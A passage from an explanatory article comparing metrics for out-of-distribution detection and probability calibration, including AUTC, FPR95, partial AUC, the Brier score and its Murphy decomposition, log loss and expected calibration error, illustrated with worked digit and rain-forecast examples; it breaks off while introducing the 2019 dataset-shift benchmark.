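Both areas turn out to be simple averages. An ID input with a score of 0.3 causes a false alarm at every threshold up to 0.3, which is 30% of the possible thresholds. Averaged over all ID inputs, the area under the false-positive curve is therefore the mean ID score. An OOD input with a score of 0.6 goes undetected at the 40% of thresholds above 0.6, so the area under the false-negative curve is one minus the mean OOD score. If $\mu_O$ and $\mu_I$ are the two means, then

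$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{\mu_I + (1 - \mu_O)}{2} = \frac{1 - (\mu_O - \mu_I)}{2}.$$

So the AUTC depends only on the gap between the two mean scores, and equals (1 − gap)/2. It is also the expected error rate for a threshold picked at random between 0 and 1, if the two kinds of error count equally. A detector that gives every input the same score has an AUTC of 50%.

| Detector | AUROC | AUTC | Gap between mean scores |
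|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5.17% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 100% | 42.72% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 100% | 29.47% | 0.41 |
| 4 | 95.49% | 43.24% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 95.49% | 34.54% | 0.31 |
| 6 | 95.49% | 18.82% | 0.62 |
| 7 | 84.68% | 32.36% | 0.35 |
| 8 | 84.68% | 31.94% | 0.36 |
| 9 | 84.68% | 40.95% | 0.18 |

Detectors 1 and 6 stand out, and detector 4 comes last despite its AUROC of over 95%. However, all three detectors in the third row rank above detector 2. This ranking is hard to accept if the developer can look at some scores before choosing a threshold, because of these four, only detector 2 can then separate the groups perfectly.

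### What the AUTC rewards

Because the AUTC formula is linear in the scores, a detector can improve its AUTC with scores that are more extreme than the true probabilities. Suppose a test set has 100 OOD and 100 ID images, and the detector cannot distinguish 70 of the OOD images from 30 of the ID ones. It has to give all 100 of these the same score, and the probability that one of them is OOD is 0.7. Raising their score from 0.7 to 1 raises the mean OOD score by 0.21 and the mean ID score by only 0.09, so the AUTC improves by 6 percentage points. A squared penalty like the Brier score's would be lowest at 0.7.

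Discarding information can improve the AUTC as well. In the earlier example with images of four letters and five digits, the mean scores are 0.38 for letters and 0.18 for digits, which gives an AUTC of 40%. If we replace every score of 0.35 or more with 1 and every lower score with 0, the means become 0.75 and 0.20 and the AUTC drops to 22.5%. The AUROC worsens slightly, from 0.80 to 0.775, because many pairs are now tied.

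Rescaling the scores changes the AUTC too. Dividing all nine scores by ten leaves the AUROC at 0.80 but moves the AUTC from 40% to 49%. A more revealing choice is to replace each score with the share of ID inputs that score below it. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, use a similar conversion to combine several scores into one. After this change, the mean ID score is 0.5 and the mean OOD score is the chance that a random OOD input outscores a random ID input, which is the AUROC. The formula then becomes

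$$\text{AUTC} = 0.75 - \frac{\text{AUROC}}{2}.$$

On this scale, all three detectors in each row would have the same AUTC: 25% in the first row, 27.3% in the second and 32.7% in the third. Everything the AUTC adds to the AUROC therefore comes from how the scores are scaled.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, the AUTC, assumes scores between 0 and 1. Distances and log-likelihoods aren't limited to that range, so researchers must convert them first, and the choice of conversion affects the result. The AUTC also does not measure whether the classifier labels ID inputs correctly. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, describes the AUTC's focus on the ID/OOD distinction as deliberate.

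Some measures of distance depend less on the scale. For example, *Sub-Band Spectral Matching with Localized Score Aggregation for Robust Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026) divides the gap between the mean scores by the standard deviation of the normal scores. Dividing every score by ten doesn't change this ratio, although squaring the scores does.

### Comparing scores that share no scale

The AUROC doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, which helps when researchers compare very different detectors. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander that develops faults such as noisy sensors or a stuck engine. One detector's score is a squared distance from typical states, another's is the negative logarithm of a density, and a third's is the error in reconstructing the input. A score of 5 means something different for each, and the scores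 have no natural conversion to a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers can still compare the detectors by AUROC, because each detector's AUROC is calculated by comparing only its own scores with each other.

A researcher may also have no basis yet for choosing a threshold. *Low-Power, Neuromorphic, Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Persistent Machine Monitoring* (2026), a paper on detecting machine faults from sound, uses the AUROC because the right threshold depends on how serious a false alarm is for the user, and because no labeled faults are available during training.

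I think the AUTC is most useful in a narrower case, where the scale has a fixed meaning and the user must set the threshold before seeing any scores.

### FPR95: one point on the curve

FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the true-positive rate is 95%. With OOD as the positive class, it is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. If the ID and OOD scores are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 95% corresponds to an FPR95 of about 25%, and an AUROC of 99% to about 5%.

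FPR95 depends on which class is positive, unlike the AUROC, which is 0.80 either way in the earlier example. If OOD is positive, the detector must flag at least 95% of the four letters, which means all of them. This requires lowering the threshold to 0.08, which also flags three of the five digits, so FPR95 is 60%. If ID is positive, the detector must accept all five digits. This requires a threshold above 0.45, which also accepts two of the four letters, so FPR95 is 50%.

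Both versions are still in use. *What Information Matters?* (2026) counts ID inputs that the detector flags, while *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) counts OOD inputs that it accepts. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, treats OOD as positive but sets the FPR95 threshold where 95% of the ID images are correctly classified. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by stating that OOD is positive and reporting the share of OOD inputs detected at a 5% false-positive rate.

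### ODIN's fall from 34.7% to 4.3%

*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) reported a well-known early result using this kind of fixed threshold. The paper introduced ODIN, which changes the softmax baseline in two ways without retraining the network. ODIN divides the logits by a temperature, often 1,000, before applying softmax. It also changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the highest class probability, which tends to raise that probability more for ID images than for OOD ones.

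ODIN lowered the false-positive rate from the baseline's 34.7% to 4.3% for a network trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped photographs from TinyImageNet as the OOD images. Liang and colleagues treat ID as positive, so these rates are the shares of OOD images that each detector mistook for ID.

The AUROC rose only from 95.3% to 99.1%, but the two measures mostly agree. If the scores followed bell curves with equal spread, this rise would imply a fall in FPR95 from about 23% to 4%. Small differences in AUROC near 100% can correspond to large differences in the number of missed images.

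In other cases the two measures do disagree. Liang and colleagues also tested a network trained on CIFAR-100. With the plain softmax baseline, its AUROC was 84.3% on Gaussian noise and 82.0% on cropped TinyImageNet photographs. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, however, it detected only 0.8% of the noise images but 33.4% of the photographs. Flagging 5% of the images at random would have detected more of the noise. The AUROC was fairly high because most of the noise images scored above most of the ID images. But the highest-scoring ID images scored above nearly all of the noise.

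Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's temperature and pixel changes using 1,000 held-out images from each OOD collection. They report that the choice of OOD images for tuning appears not to matter. Later results for ODIN have been much less favourable. In the CIFAR-10 comparison in *RankOOD* (2025), ODIN's average FPR95 was 76% on near-OOD images and 58% on far-OOD images, compared with 48% and 32% for plain softmax.

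ODIN also shows how strongly the AUTC depends on scale. At a temperature of 1,000, softmax gives each of the ten classes a probability close to 10%. Even if the top logit is 20 above the average, its class gets only about 10.2%, so one minus the maximum probability would stay between about 0.898 and 0.900 for every image. The AUTC of these raw scores would be almost exactly 50%, the value for a useless detector, even though the AUROC is 99.1%.

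### Precision when OOD inputs are rare

Someone who receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be right. That likelihood is the detector's precision, the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and it depends on how common OOD inputs are as well as on the detector.

Suppose a detector has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and 1% of inputs are OOD. Among 10,000 inputs, 100 are OOD and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 ID inputs. Only 95 of its 1,085 alarms are correct, so its precision is about 9%. In general, with prevalence $\pi$,

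$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

If half of the inputs were OOD, the same detector's precision would be 90%. When OOD inputs are rare, reducing the false-positive rate usually matters more than detecting the last few. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies this formula to detectors of AI-generated images. At a prevalence of 1%, a single detector's precision was 57%, while an ensemble's was 13% because its false-positive rate was 9.4 times as high. According to the paper, this reverses the practical interpretation of its main results.

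The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall (the true-positive rate) at every threshold. Researchers often calculate the area under it as average precision, which is the mean of the precisions measured as each positive input is detected. When the nine images are ranked from highest score to lowest, the precision at the four letters is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/7, so the average precision is 0.83. With digits as the positive class, the same scores give 0.85.

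The two versions can differ much more when one group is larger. If we copy each digit 100 times, average precision falls to 0.51 for letters and rises above 0.99 for digits, while the AUROC remains 0.80. *AgriSense* (2026), a study of a system for detecting plant disease, compared the same kind of OOD images with two ID groups. OOD images made up 1.3% of the total in one comparison and 18.5% in the other. *AgriSense* warns that a higher average precision in the second would not by itself mean better detection.

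The choice of positive class can determine whether a new method appears to be an improvement. In one comparison by Liang and colleagues, which used a different CIFAR-10 network and resized TinyImageNet photographs, ODIN raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 89.9% to 93.6% when OOD was the positive class, but lowered it from 89.7% to 89.0% when ID was.

### Measuring only the useful part of the curve

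Partial AUC measures the area under the ROC curve over a limited range of false-positive rates, a compromise between using the whole curve and using a single point. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) gives several reasons to focus on low rates. For example, security software that blocks harmless programs disrupts people's work, and false alarms in medicine lead to unnecessary biopsies.

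Dividing the partial AUROC up to a false-positive rate of 10% by 0.1 gives the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than an ID input drawn at random from the highest-scoring 10%. In the example with nine images and a limit of 20%, only the highest-scoring of the five digits counts. Two of the four letters score higher than that digit, so the partial AUROC divided by 0.2 is 0.50, compared with a full AUROC of 0.80.

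Partial AUROC is common in research on detecting faulty machines by their sound. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (2026), which describes a competition in this field, defines the official score as the harmonic mean of full AUROCs and partial AUROCs up to a false-positive rate of 10%. Low values pull a harmonic mean down strongly, so an entry can't easily make up for many false alarms on one machine by doing well on another.

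A cosmology competition scores detectors only at the low false-positive end of the ROC curve. In *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge*, Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026) ask entrants to find simulated maps of the universe's matter that rest on different physical assumptions from the training maps, without giving them any OOD examples. An entry's score is its average true-positive rate at 100 false-positive rates between 0.1% and 5%, spaced so that the smallest rates get the most weight. Random guessing would score about 1.3%. Dai and colleagues chose the range of false-positive rates to match the levels of statistical significance that scientists care about when they look for anomalies.

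A partial area depends on a chosen range, and when two detectors' ROC curves cross, that choice can change which detector scores higher. A narrow range also uses fewer of the ID inputs, which makes the result less precise.

### Choosing a threshold in advance

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that researchers should use one threshold for all OOD collections and set it without the OOD data used for testing. FPR95 breaks both rules when OOD is the positive class, because its threshold is set to detect 95% of each OOD test collection and so changes between collections. A deployed system can't adjust its threshold to suit inputs it hasn't yet seen.

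When ID is the positive class, the FPR95 threshold depends only on ID data and can stay the same across collections. Benchmarks often calculate it from the ID test images, but a developer would have to use earlier data. *AgriSense* sets its threshold at the fifth percentile of the classifier's confidence on validation images, so about 95% of them pass. It notes that new ID images may pass at a different rate.

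A detector's scores can still rank examples well when a threshold chosen on validation data performs much worse on new data. *SECURE-AI* (2026) describes a system that recognizes coughs and rejects sounds too far from its reference examples. The threshold that worked best on the validation recordings, 39.5, gave an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 82.0% there and 34.3% on the test recordings. The reference examples came from the validation recordings, which made distances there artificially small. Real coughs in the test set had an average distance of 44.7, so the system rejected many of them. Yet the distances still separated real coughs from false detections with an AUROC of 0.86.

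*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection From Semantic Similarity Scores* (2020) found that the scores of ID inputs also shifted significantly between training runs. It suggests setting a separate threshold for each of five runs and taking a majority vote.

Even a threshold that works as intended on ID inputs may be too strict to catch faults in time. In the lunar lander tests, the detector with the highest average AUROC, 0.874, raised the alarm an average of 272 steps after a fault began, out of a possible 334. Another detector, with an AUROC of 0.839, took only 49 steps. Their FPR95s were almost the same, at 37.8% and 38.4%. Mittag and colleagues explain that the slower detector's threshold was the highest score it gave any held-out normal data, while most of the others used a high percentile. The delay therefore reflects the threshold rule as well as the quality of the score, and a less strict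 rule might have made the slower detector much faster.

The opposite problem is a threshold that lets too many OOD inputs through. *ASAT* (2025) points out that a threshold set to accept 95% of ID inputs doesn't limit how many OOD inputs the detector accepts. It proposes having people label some of the OOD inputs that arrive after deployment and using those labels to update the score and the threshold.

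A detector can also have a good FPR95 on one kind of ID data and a poor one on another. De la Jara and colleagues tested seven detectors on 17 ID datasets, using models trained on images and text. Every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one dataset. On photographs of bird species, a score based on the highest raw match between image and class name had an FPR95 of 2%, compared with 23% for a softmax version, which discards the overall level of the matches. The softmax version did better on ImageNet.

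The number of false alarms an hour also depends on how often a system makes a decision. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, tested detectors of unusual events in surveillance video. When he trained and tested them on the same dataset, the average AUROC was 0.704. At the threshold that caught 90% of the unusual frames, the median detector raised 26,406 false alarms an hour.

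This count treats each of the 36,000 frames in an hour as a separate decision, so a real system that merged neighbouring alarms would report far fewer. The false-positive rate is about 73%, close to the 70% that bell-shaped scores with an AUROC of 0.704 would give. Here the AUROC alone was low enough to predict the problem, but calculating the number of alarms a guard would face also required a threshold and a frame rate.

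## Rain forecasts: what the Brier score measures

The AUROC can't show whether events given a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time. Meteorologists worked on this problem long before neural networks, and Brier (1950) wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that they had argued for more than half a century about how to grade weather forecasts. One difficulty was that forecasters could exploit the grading system. If the US Weather Bureau, where Brier worked, had graded forecasters only on their share of correct forecasts, one in a dry region could have scored well by never predicting rain.

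Brier proposed a way to score probability forecasts, designed to give forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. He illustrated it with ten real forecasts, which scored 0.19, where lower is better. It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who gave a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42, and one who gave 20% every time would have scored 0.44.

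Some of Brier's colleagues criticized the method when the Bureau tried it on six-hour rain forecasts. Brier thought most of them had either misunderstood it or were disillusioned to find how rarely they could predict rain with much confidence.

### One name, several scales

For an event that either happens or doesn't, the usual formula is

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(p_t - y_t)^2,$$

where $p_t$ is the forecast probability on occasion $t$, and $y_t$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% adds a penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The score runs from 0 to 1.

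Brier's own formula also covers events with more than two possible outcomes. It adds up the squared differences for all $K$ classes:

$$\text{BS}_{\text{sum}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{tk} - y_{tk})^2.$$

This version runs from 0 to 2. For rain, it gives twice the score of the first formula, because "no rain" counts as a second class and always has the same squared error as "rain". On the scale from 0 to 1, Brier's ten forecasts would get 0.095.

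Both versions are still in use, along with a third. Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, sum over the classes as Brier did, and note that some people call half of this sum the Brier score. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, divide the sum by the number of classes. The table shows how much the choice of version matters for the digit classifier from the first section.

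| Prediction | Summed over classes | Divided by ten |
|---|---|---|
| 92% for "7", and the image shows a 7 | 0.009 | 0.0009 |
| 10% for every digit | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 92% for "7", but the image shows a 1 | 1.76 | 0.18 |
| 100% for a wrong digit | 2.00 | 0.20 |

A score of 0.09 could come from a good classifier or from one that has learned nothing. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, dividing by the number of classes lowers the worst possible score to 0.002.

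Ferrer and Ramos suggest dividing the Brier score by the score of a forecaster who always states the overall class frequencies. The scale then cancels, and a ratio above 1 means the classifier does worse than this constant forecast. Brier's ten forecasts have a ratio of 0.19/0.42, or 0.45. Below, rain forecasts use the formula that runs from 0 to 1, and examples with more than two classes use the sum.

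### Why the true probability scores best

Suppose the true probability of rain is $q$ and the forecaster states $p$. The penalty is $(1-p)^2$ if it rains and $p^2$ if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = p^2 - 2pq + q = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecaster has no control over $q(1-q)$. The other part, $(p-q)^2$, is zero when $p$ equals $q$ and positive otherwise. The forecaster therefore gets the best average score only by stating the true probability. A score with this property is called strictly proper.

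Squaring the error is essential. If the true probability of rain is 70%, an honest forecast has an expected squared error of 0.21, while a forecast of 100% has 0.30. With the absolute error, the honest forecast would get 0.42 and the 100% forecast 0.30, so forecasters would do best to round every probability to 0% or 100%. The AUTC favours exaggeration for the same reason.

With several classes, the expected penalty is $\sum_k (p_k-q_k)^2 + \sum_k q_k(1-q_k)$, and the same argument applies. The error rate has a weaker version of the property. Ferrer and Ramos classify the error rate as proper but not strictly proper, because the true probabilities give the lowest expected error rate, but many other probabilities do too. For example, a two-class classifier that gives the right class a probability of 51% has the same error rate as one that gives it 99%.

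The lowest expected Brier score is $q(1-q)$, which depends on the problem. It is 0.25 for a fair coin, but 0.25 would be a very poor score for forecasting rain in a desert, so it makes little sense to compare raw Brier scores from different datasets. Because the Brier score is proper, honest forecasts score best on average, but on any single rainy day a reckless forecast of 100% scores better than an honest 70%.

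### Ten days of forecasts

Suppose a forecaster forecasts an 80% chance of rain on five days and a 20% chance on the other five. It rains on three of the 80% days and one of the 20% days.

| Forecast | Rainy days | Dry days | Penalty per rainy day | Penalty per dry day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1.40 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.80 |

The total is 2.20 over ten days, so the Brier score is 0.22. We can also calculate an AUROC, with rainy days as the positive class and the forecast as the score. The four rainy and six dry days make 24 pairs. The rainy day has the higher forecast in 12 of them, and 10 are ties, which count as half each, so the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71.

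To see where the 0.22 comes from, we can look at the days with the same forecast together. Let $P_k$ be the forecast in group $k$, $o_k$ the share of its days that were rainy, and $w_k$ the group's share of all days. The algebra that proved the score proper works just as well with an observed frequency in place of a true probability, so the average penalty within the group is $(P_k-o_k)^2 + o_k(1-o_k)$. Averaging over the groups gives

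$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (P_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\sum_k w_k\, o_k(1-o_k)}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

The calibration term is 0.02, all of it from the days with an 80% forecast, when it rained only 60% of the time. The refinement term, which measures how mixed the outcomes are within each group, is 0.20. It would be zero if every group were entirely rainy or entirely dry.

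We can split refinement again by comparing each group with the overall frequency of rain, $\bar{o}$, which is 40% here. The refinement term equals $\bar{o} - \sum_k w_k o_k^2$, and the variance of the group frequencies, $\sum_k w_k(o_k-\bar{o})^2$, equals $\sum_k w_k o_k^2 - \bar{o}^2$. These two add up to $\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$, so

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (o_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (P_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}.$$

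For the ten days, this is 0.22 = 0.24 − 0.04 + 0.02. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this decomposition in 1973. The calibration term is also called "reliability", which is confusing because a perfectly reliable forecaster has a reliability of zero.

In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert gets the same three terms by scoring three sets of forecasts. The original forecasts score 0.22. If we recalibrate them by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain in its group, so that 0.8 becomes 0.6 and 0.2 stays the same, the score falls to 0.20. A constant forecast of 0.4 scores 0.24. Reliability is the 0.02 by which recalibration lowers the score, and resolution is the 0.04 by which the recalibrated forecasts score lower than the constant one.

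Recalibration leaves the AUROC at 17/24, because the rainier group still has the higher forecast, and it doesn't change the resolution in the example either. Zhu and Ebert explain in their guidance on forecast verification that statistical correction can always repair reliability in principle but can't improve resolution. To improve resolution, the forecaster would need a better way to tell rainy days from dry ones, such as new radar data.

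Resolution and AUROC both describe how well the forecasts separate the outcomes, but only AUROC depends on the direction of the forecasts. Suppose the forecaster had mixed up the labels and said 20% on the five rainier days and 80% on the five drier ones. The resolution would still be 0.04, because the groups haven't changed, but the AUROC would fall to 7/24, or 0.29. The Brier score would rise to 0.46, because the reversal worsens calibration and raises the reliability term to 0.26.

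Ten days are also far too few to show that one set of forecasts is better than another. The Brier score averages only ten penalties here, and its standard error is about 0.09. The improvement from 0.22 to 0.20 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.05, and we chose the new forecast of 0.6 after seeing the outcomes.

### A lower score does not mean better calibration

The constant forecast of 40% is perfectly calibrated over the ten days, since it rained on 40% of them, and it scores 0.24. The original forecasts are less well calibrated, with a reliability term of 0.02, but they have a better Brier score, 0.22, because their resolution exceeds their reliability term.

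Papers nevertheless often report the Brier score as a measure of calibration. Gruber and Buettner, in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, list it among the calibration metrics still widely used, and point out that it also reflects how well the model fits the data. Brier had separated the two aspects in 1950. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, it rained only half the times the forecasters had said 80% or more. He concluded that they should adjust their scale, but added that matching the observed frequencies would not make forecasts useful unless the probabilities were also often near 0% and 100%.

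A lower Brier score does mean better calibration in one common case, when we change the forecasts with a formula that we could undo. Days with different forecasts then never end up in the same group, so the refinement term can't change, and any change in the score comes from calibration. Replacing 0.8 with 0.6 was a change of this kind, and so is dividing a network's logits by a temperature. Gruber and Buettner use this fact to measure how much a recalibration method helps. It doesn't apply when we compare two differently trained networks, because each network sorts the images into its own groups.

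The Brier score also sets an upper limit on calibration error. Refinement can't be negative, so a network with a summed Brier score of 0.05 has a reliability term of at most 0.05. According to *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025), this limit approaches the true calibration error as a model's accuracy increases. For an inaccurate model, the limit may not be very informative.

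### What calibration cannot reveal

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example of a perfectly calibrated forecast that hides large differences in the true probabilities. To put the example in terms of rain, suppose half of all days have a 90% chance of rain and the other half have a 10% chance. A forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who could tell the two kinds of day apart and gave the true probability for each would get 0.09. The difference of 0.16 is the grouping loss, which comes from giving the same forecast to days with different true probabilities.

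Refinement consists of grouping loss and irreducible loss. Kull and Flach illustrate this with eight test cases. A model gives four of them a 90% probability of belonging to class 1. Two of the four are certain to belong to it and the other two have an even chance, so the right probability for the group is 75%. Recalibration can lower 90% to 75%, but it can't separate the two pairs. To separate them, the model has to use a feature of the inputs that it currently ignores.

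Kull and Flach call the sum of calibration loss and grouping loss "epistemic loss", because it is what a model loses by not making the best use of its inputs. The irreducible loss corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty. The Brier score includes all three losses, but we can't tell from forecasts and outcomes alone how much of the refinement loss is grouping loss and how much is irreducible. For that, we would need to know the true probability for each input. With real data, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest using a powerful reference model's predictions in place of the true probabilities, but the estimate is then only as good as that model.

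Ferrer and Ramos conclude that calibration metrics should not be used to judge how good a classifier's probabilities are. They would use a proper score to choose between systems, and a calibration metric only during development, to decide whether a system needs recalibration. If one system has lower calibration error and another has a lower error rate, it is unclear from those two metrics which to choose. A proper score combines both aspects in one number.

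This seems right as a general rule, but it doesn't guarantee the best choice for every user. Suppose a farmer would lose $100 of hay on each rainy day and can prevent this by covering the hay for $70. He covers it whenever the forecast is above 70%. With the original forecasts, he pays $350 to cover it on five days and loses $100 on the one rainy day with a 20% forecast, for a total of $450. With the constant forecast of 40%, he never covers the hay and loses $400. The Brier score averages over many possible costs, and the constant forecast has the worse score. It still serves this farmer better, because he takes the forecasts at face value and 80% was too high.

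### Log loss and rare events

Log loss, the other widely used strictly proper score, is the average of $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Bröcker (2008) showed in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that every strictly proper score splits into uncertainty, resolution and reliability, for any finite number of classes. DeGroot and Fienberg had earlier found a similar result for two classes. The log loss of the ten-day forecasts is 0.639 = 0.673 (uncertainty) − 0.086 (resolution) + 0.052 (reliability).

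Log loss and the Brier score differ most on rare events. Suppose a storm occurs on one day in 100, and each of three forecasters gives a storm their own fixed probability every day.

| Stated probability of a storm | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0100 | infinite |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| 15% | 0.0295 | 0.18 |

The forecaster who says 1% gets the best Brier score and the best log loss. But a forecaster who says storms never happen gets almost the same Brier score, and a much better one than the cautious forecaster who says 15%. Log loss ranks the 15% forecast ahead of the claim that storms never happen. A good Brier score is therefore weak evidence that a classifier does well on a rare but important class, such as a dangerous disease.

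An advantage of the Brier score over log loss is that it is bounded. As Ferrer and Ramos point out, log loss becomes infinite if the classifier gives the right class a probability of zero on even one test image. Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero in theory, but a computer may round them to zero. A single image, perhaps one with a wrong label, could then make the log loss useless for comparing classifiers.

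With more than two classes, the Brier score also depends on how the classifier divides the probability among the wrong classes. Suppose one digit classifier gives 50% to the right digit and 50% to a single wrong one, while another gives 45% to the right digit and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. The second has the better (lower) summed Brier score, 0.34 against 0.50. Log loss depends only on the probability given to the right digit, so the first classifier does better on that measure, with 0.69 against 0.80.

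Some comparisons between forecasters come out the same under every strictly proper score. Bröcker defines one forecaster as better informed than another if she could imitate the other's forecasts by adding suitable randomness to her own. He proves that the better-informed forecaster's resolution is at least as high under every such score, so if both are perfectly calibrated, log loss and the Brier score can't rank them in opposite orders.

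### Expected calibration error

Machine learning papers most often measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, for example ten bins of equal width. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of correct predictions, and then average the absolute differences, giving more weight to bins with more predictions:

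$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|.$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\text{acc}_m$ is the share that were correct, and $\text{conf}_m$ is their average confidence. For the rain forecasts, we can replace $\text{acc}_m$ with the frequency of rain and $\text{conf}_m$ with the forecast probability. The ECE of the original ten forecasts is 0.10, because half of them are 0.2 too high. It falls to zero after recalibration, but it is also zero for the constant forecast of 40%, because the ECE does not measure resolution.

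With more than two classes, the standard ECE checks only the probability of the predicted class. Suppose a medical classifier assigns many similar patients a 70% probability of a harmless growth, 25% of an infection and 5% of cancer. If the true frequencies are 70%, 5% and 25%, the ECE is zero even though cancer is five times as common as predicted. The reliability term of the summed Brier score is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, because the infection and cancer probabilities are each off by 0.2.

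Gruber and Buettner prove that the ECE and several related measures can miss severe miscalibration. With ten classes, these measures can all be zero while the Brier reliability term is at least 0.89, out of a maximum of 2. Gruber and Buettner also mention cancer as a case where a low probability can matter even when another diagnosis is more likely.

Binning can hide errors too. Suppose one bin contains equal numbers of forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8, but it rains after 80% of the first group and 60% of the second. The average forecast and the overall frequency of rain are both 0.7, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although every forecast differs from the frequency in its group by 0.2.

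A small test set has the opposite effect. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 25 predictions with 80% confidence, the share that are correct will typically differ from 80% by about 6 percentage points. The ECE counts this chance difference as miscalibration. With 2,500 predictions, the typical difference is only about 0.6 points. Gruber and Buettner found that this bias changes fastest with the size of the test set when the true calibration error is low, so the ECE can be especially misleading about well-calibrated classifiers.

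Not all of these problems come from measuring the gap as an absolute difference. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) defends the absolute difference because it is easy to interpret and puts an upper bound on how far miscalibration can distort the expected outcome of a decision. Ferrer and Ramos object that no proper score produces it, so it can't be one of the terms that add up to an overall score. These positions are compatible, since an average error of 0.10 is easier to understand than a reliability term of 0.02, but only the reliability term shows how much of the Brier score comes from poor calibration.

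### Estimating calibration from a proper score

The ten-day example was easy to decompose because the forecaster used only two probabilities, but a neural network may never give the same probability twice. Each group then contains a single prediction, and its observed frequency is either 0 or 1. Replacing each prediction with that frequency would give perfect forecasts, so the refinement term would be zero and the entire Brier score would count as calibration error. The problem is milder with larger groups, but *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition* shows that calculating the terms directly from a sample still overestimates how much recalibration could improve the forecasts.

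Researchers usually put the forecasts into bins, but then the three terms may no longer add up to the score. Siegert explains that the terms describe the average forecast in each bin rather than the individual forecasts. Suppose the five forecasts of 0.8 were instead 0.9 on the three rainy days and 0.65 on the two dry ones. Their average is still 0.8, so the terms still add up to 0.22, but the actual Brier score is 0.17. The binned terms don't measure the forecaster's success in telling rainy days from dry ones within the bin.

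Chatterjee and Barber (2026) note in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that nobody can estimate the ECE with guaranteed accuracy without making assumptions about the data. They propose rankECE, which compares examples that have neighbouring forecast probabilities instead of using fixed bins. In their theory and experiments, it approximates the ECE better than binned estimates do.

Ferrer and Ramos recently returned to Siegert's idea of comparing scores before and after recalibration. They fit a recalibration formula, preferably on separate data, and measure how much it improves a proper score on the test data. They call this improvement the calibration loss. It requires no bins and covers the probabilities of all the classes. It is also the improvement a developer would get by adding that recalibration step to the system.

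*V-ECE* (2026) uses the same subtraction to estimate the calibration term of any proper score. The best possible recalibration would give the exact term, but researchers have to learn the recalibration from limited data. If their method fits the problem badly, the score will improve too little and the classifier will look better calibrated than it is.

The data for recalibration also have to resemble the inputs the system will receive later. Ferrer and Ramos cite earlier results that suggest a mismatch between the two harms calibration more than it harms a classifier's ability to tell the classes apart. A small calibration loss on familiar images therefore doesn't guarantee a small loss on shifted ones.

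## The 2019 dataset-shift benchmark: the Brier score when inputs change

Developers can check a classifier's probabilities on held-out data before release, but its inputs may change afterwards, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner or people use a website differently at Christmas. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues ran what they believed was the first large comparison of how reliable different methods' probabilities remain under such changes. They trained classifiers on ordinary data, then altered the test inputs by increasing amounts without changing the correct answers.

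They compared seven ways of getting class probabilities from a neural network:

| Method | How it produces probabilities |
|---|---|
| Plain softmax | Uses one network's softmax output, as in the 2016 baseline |
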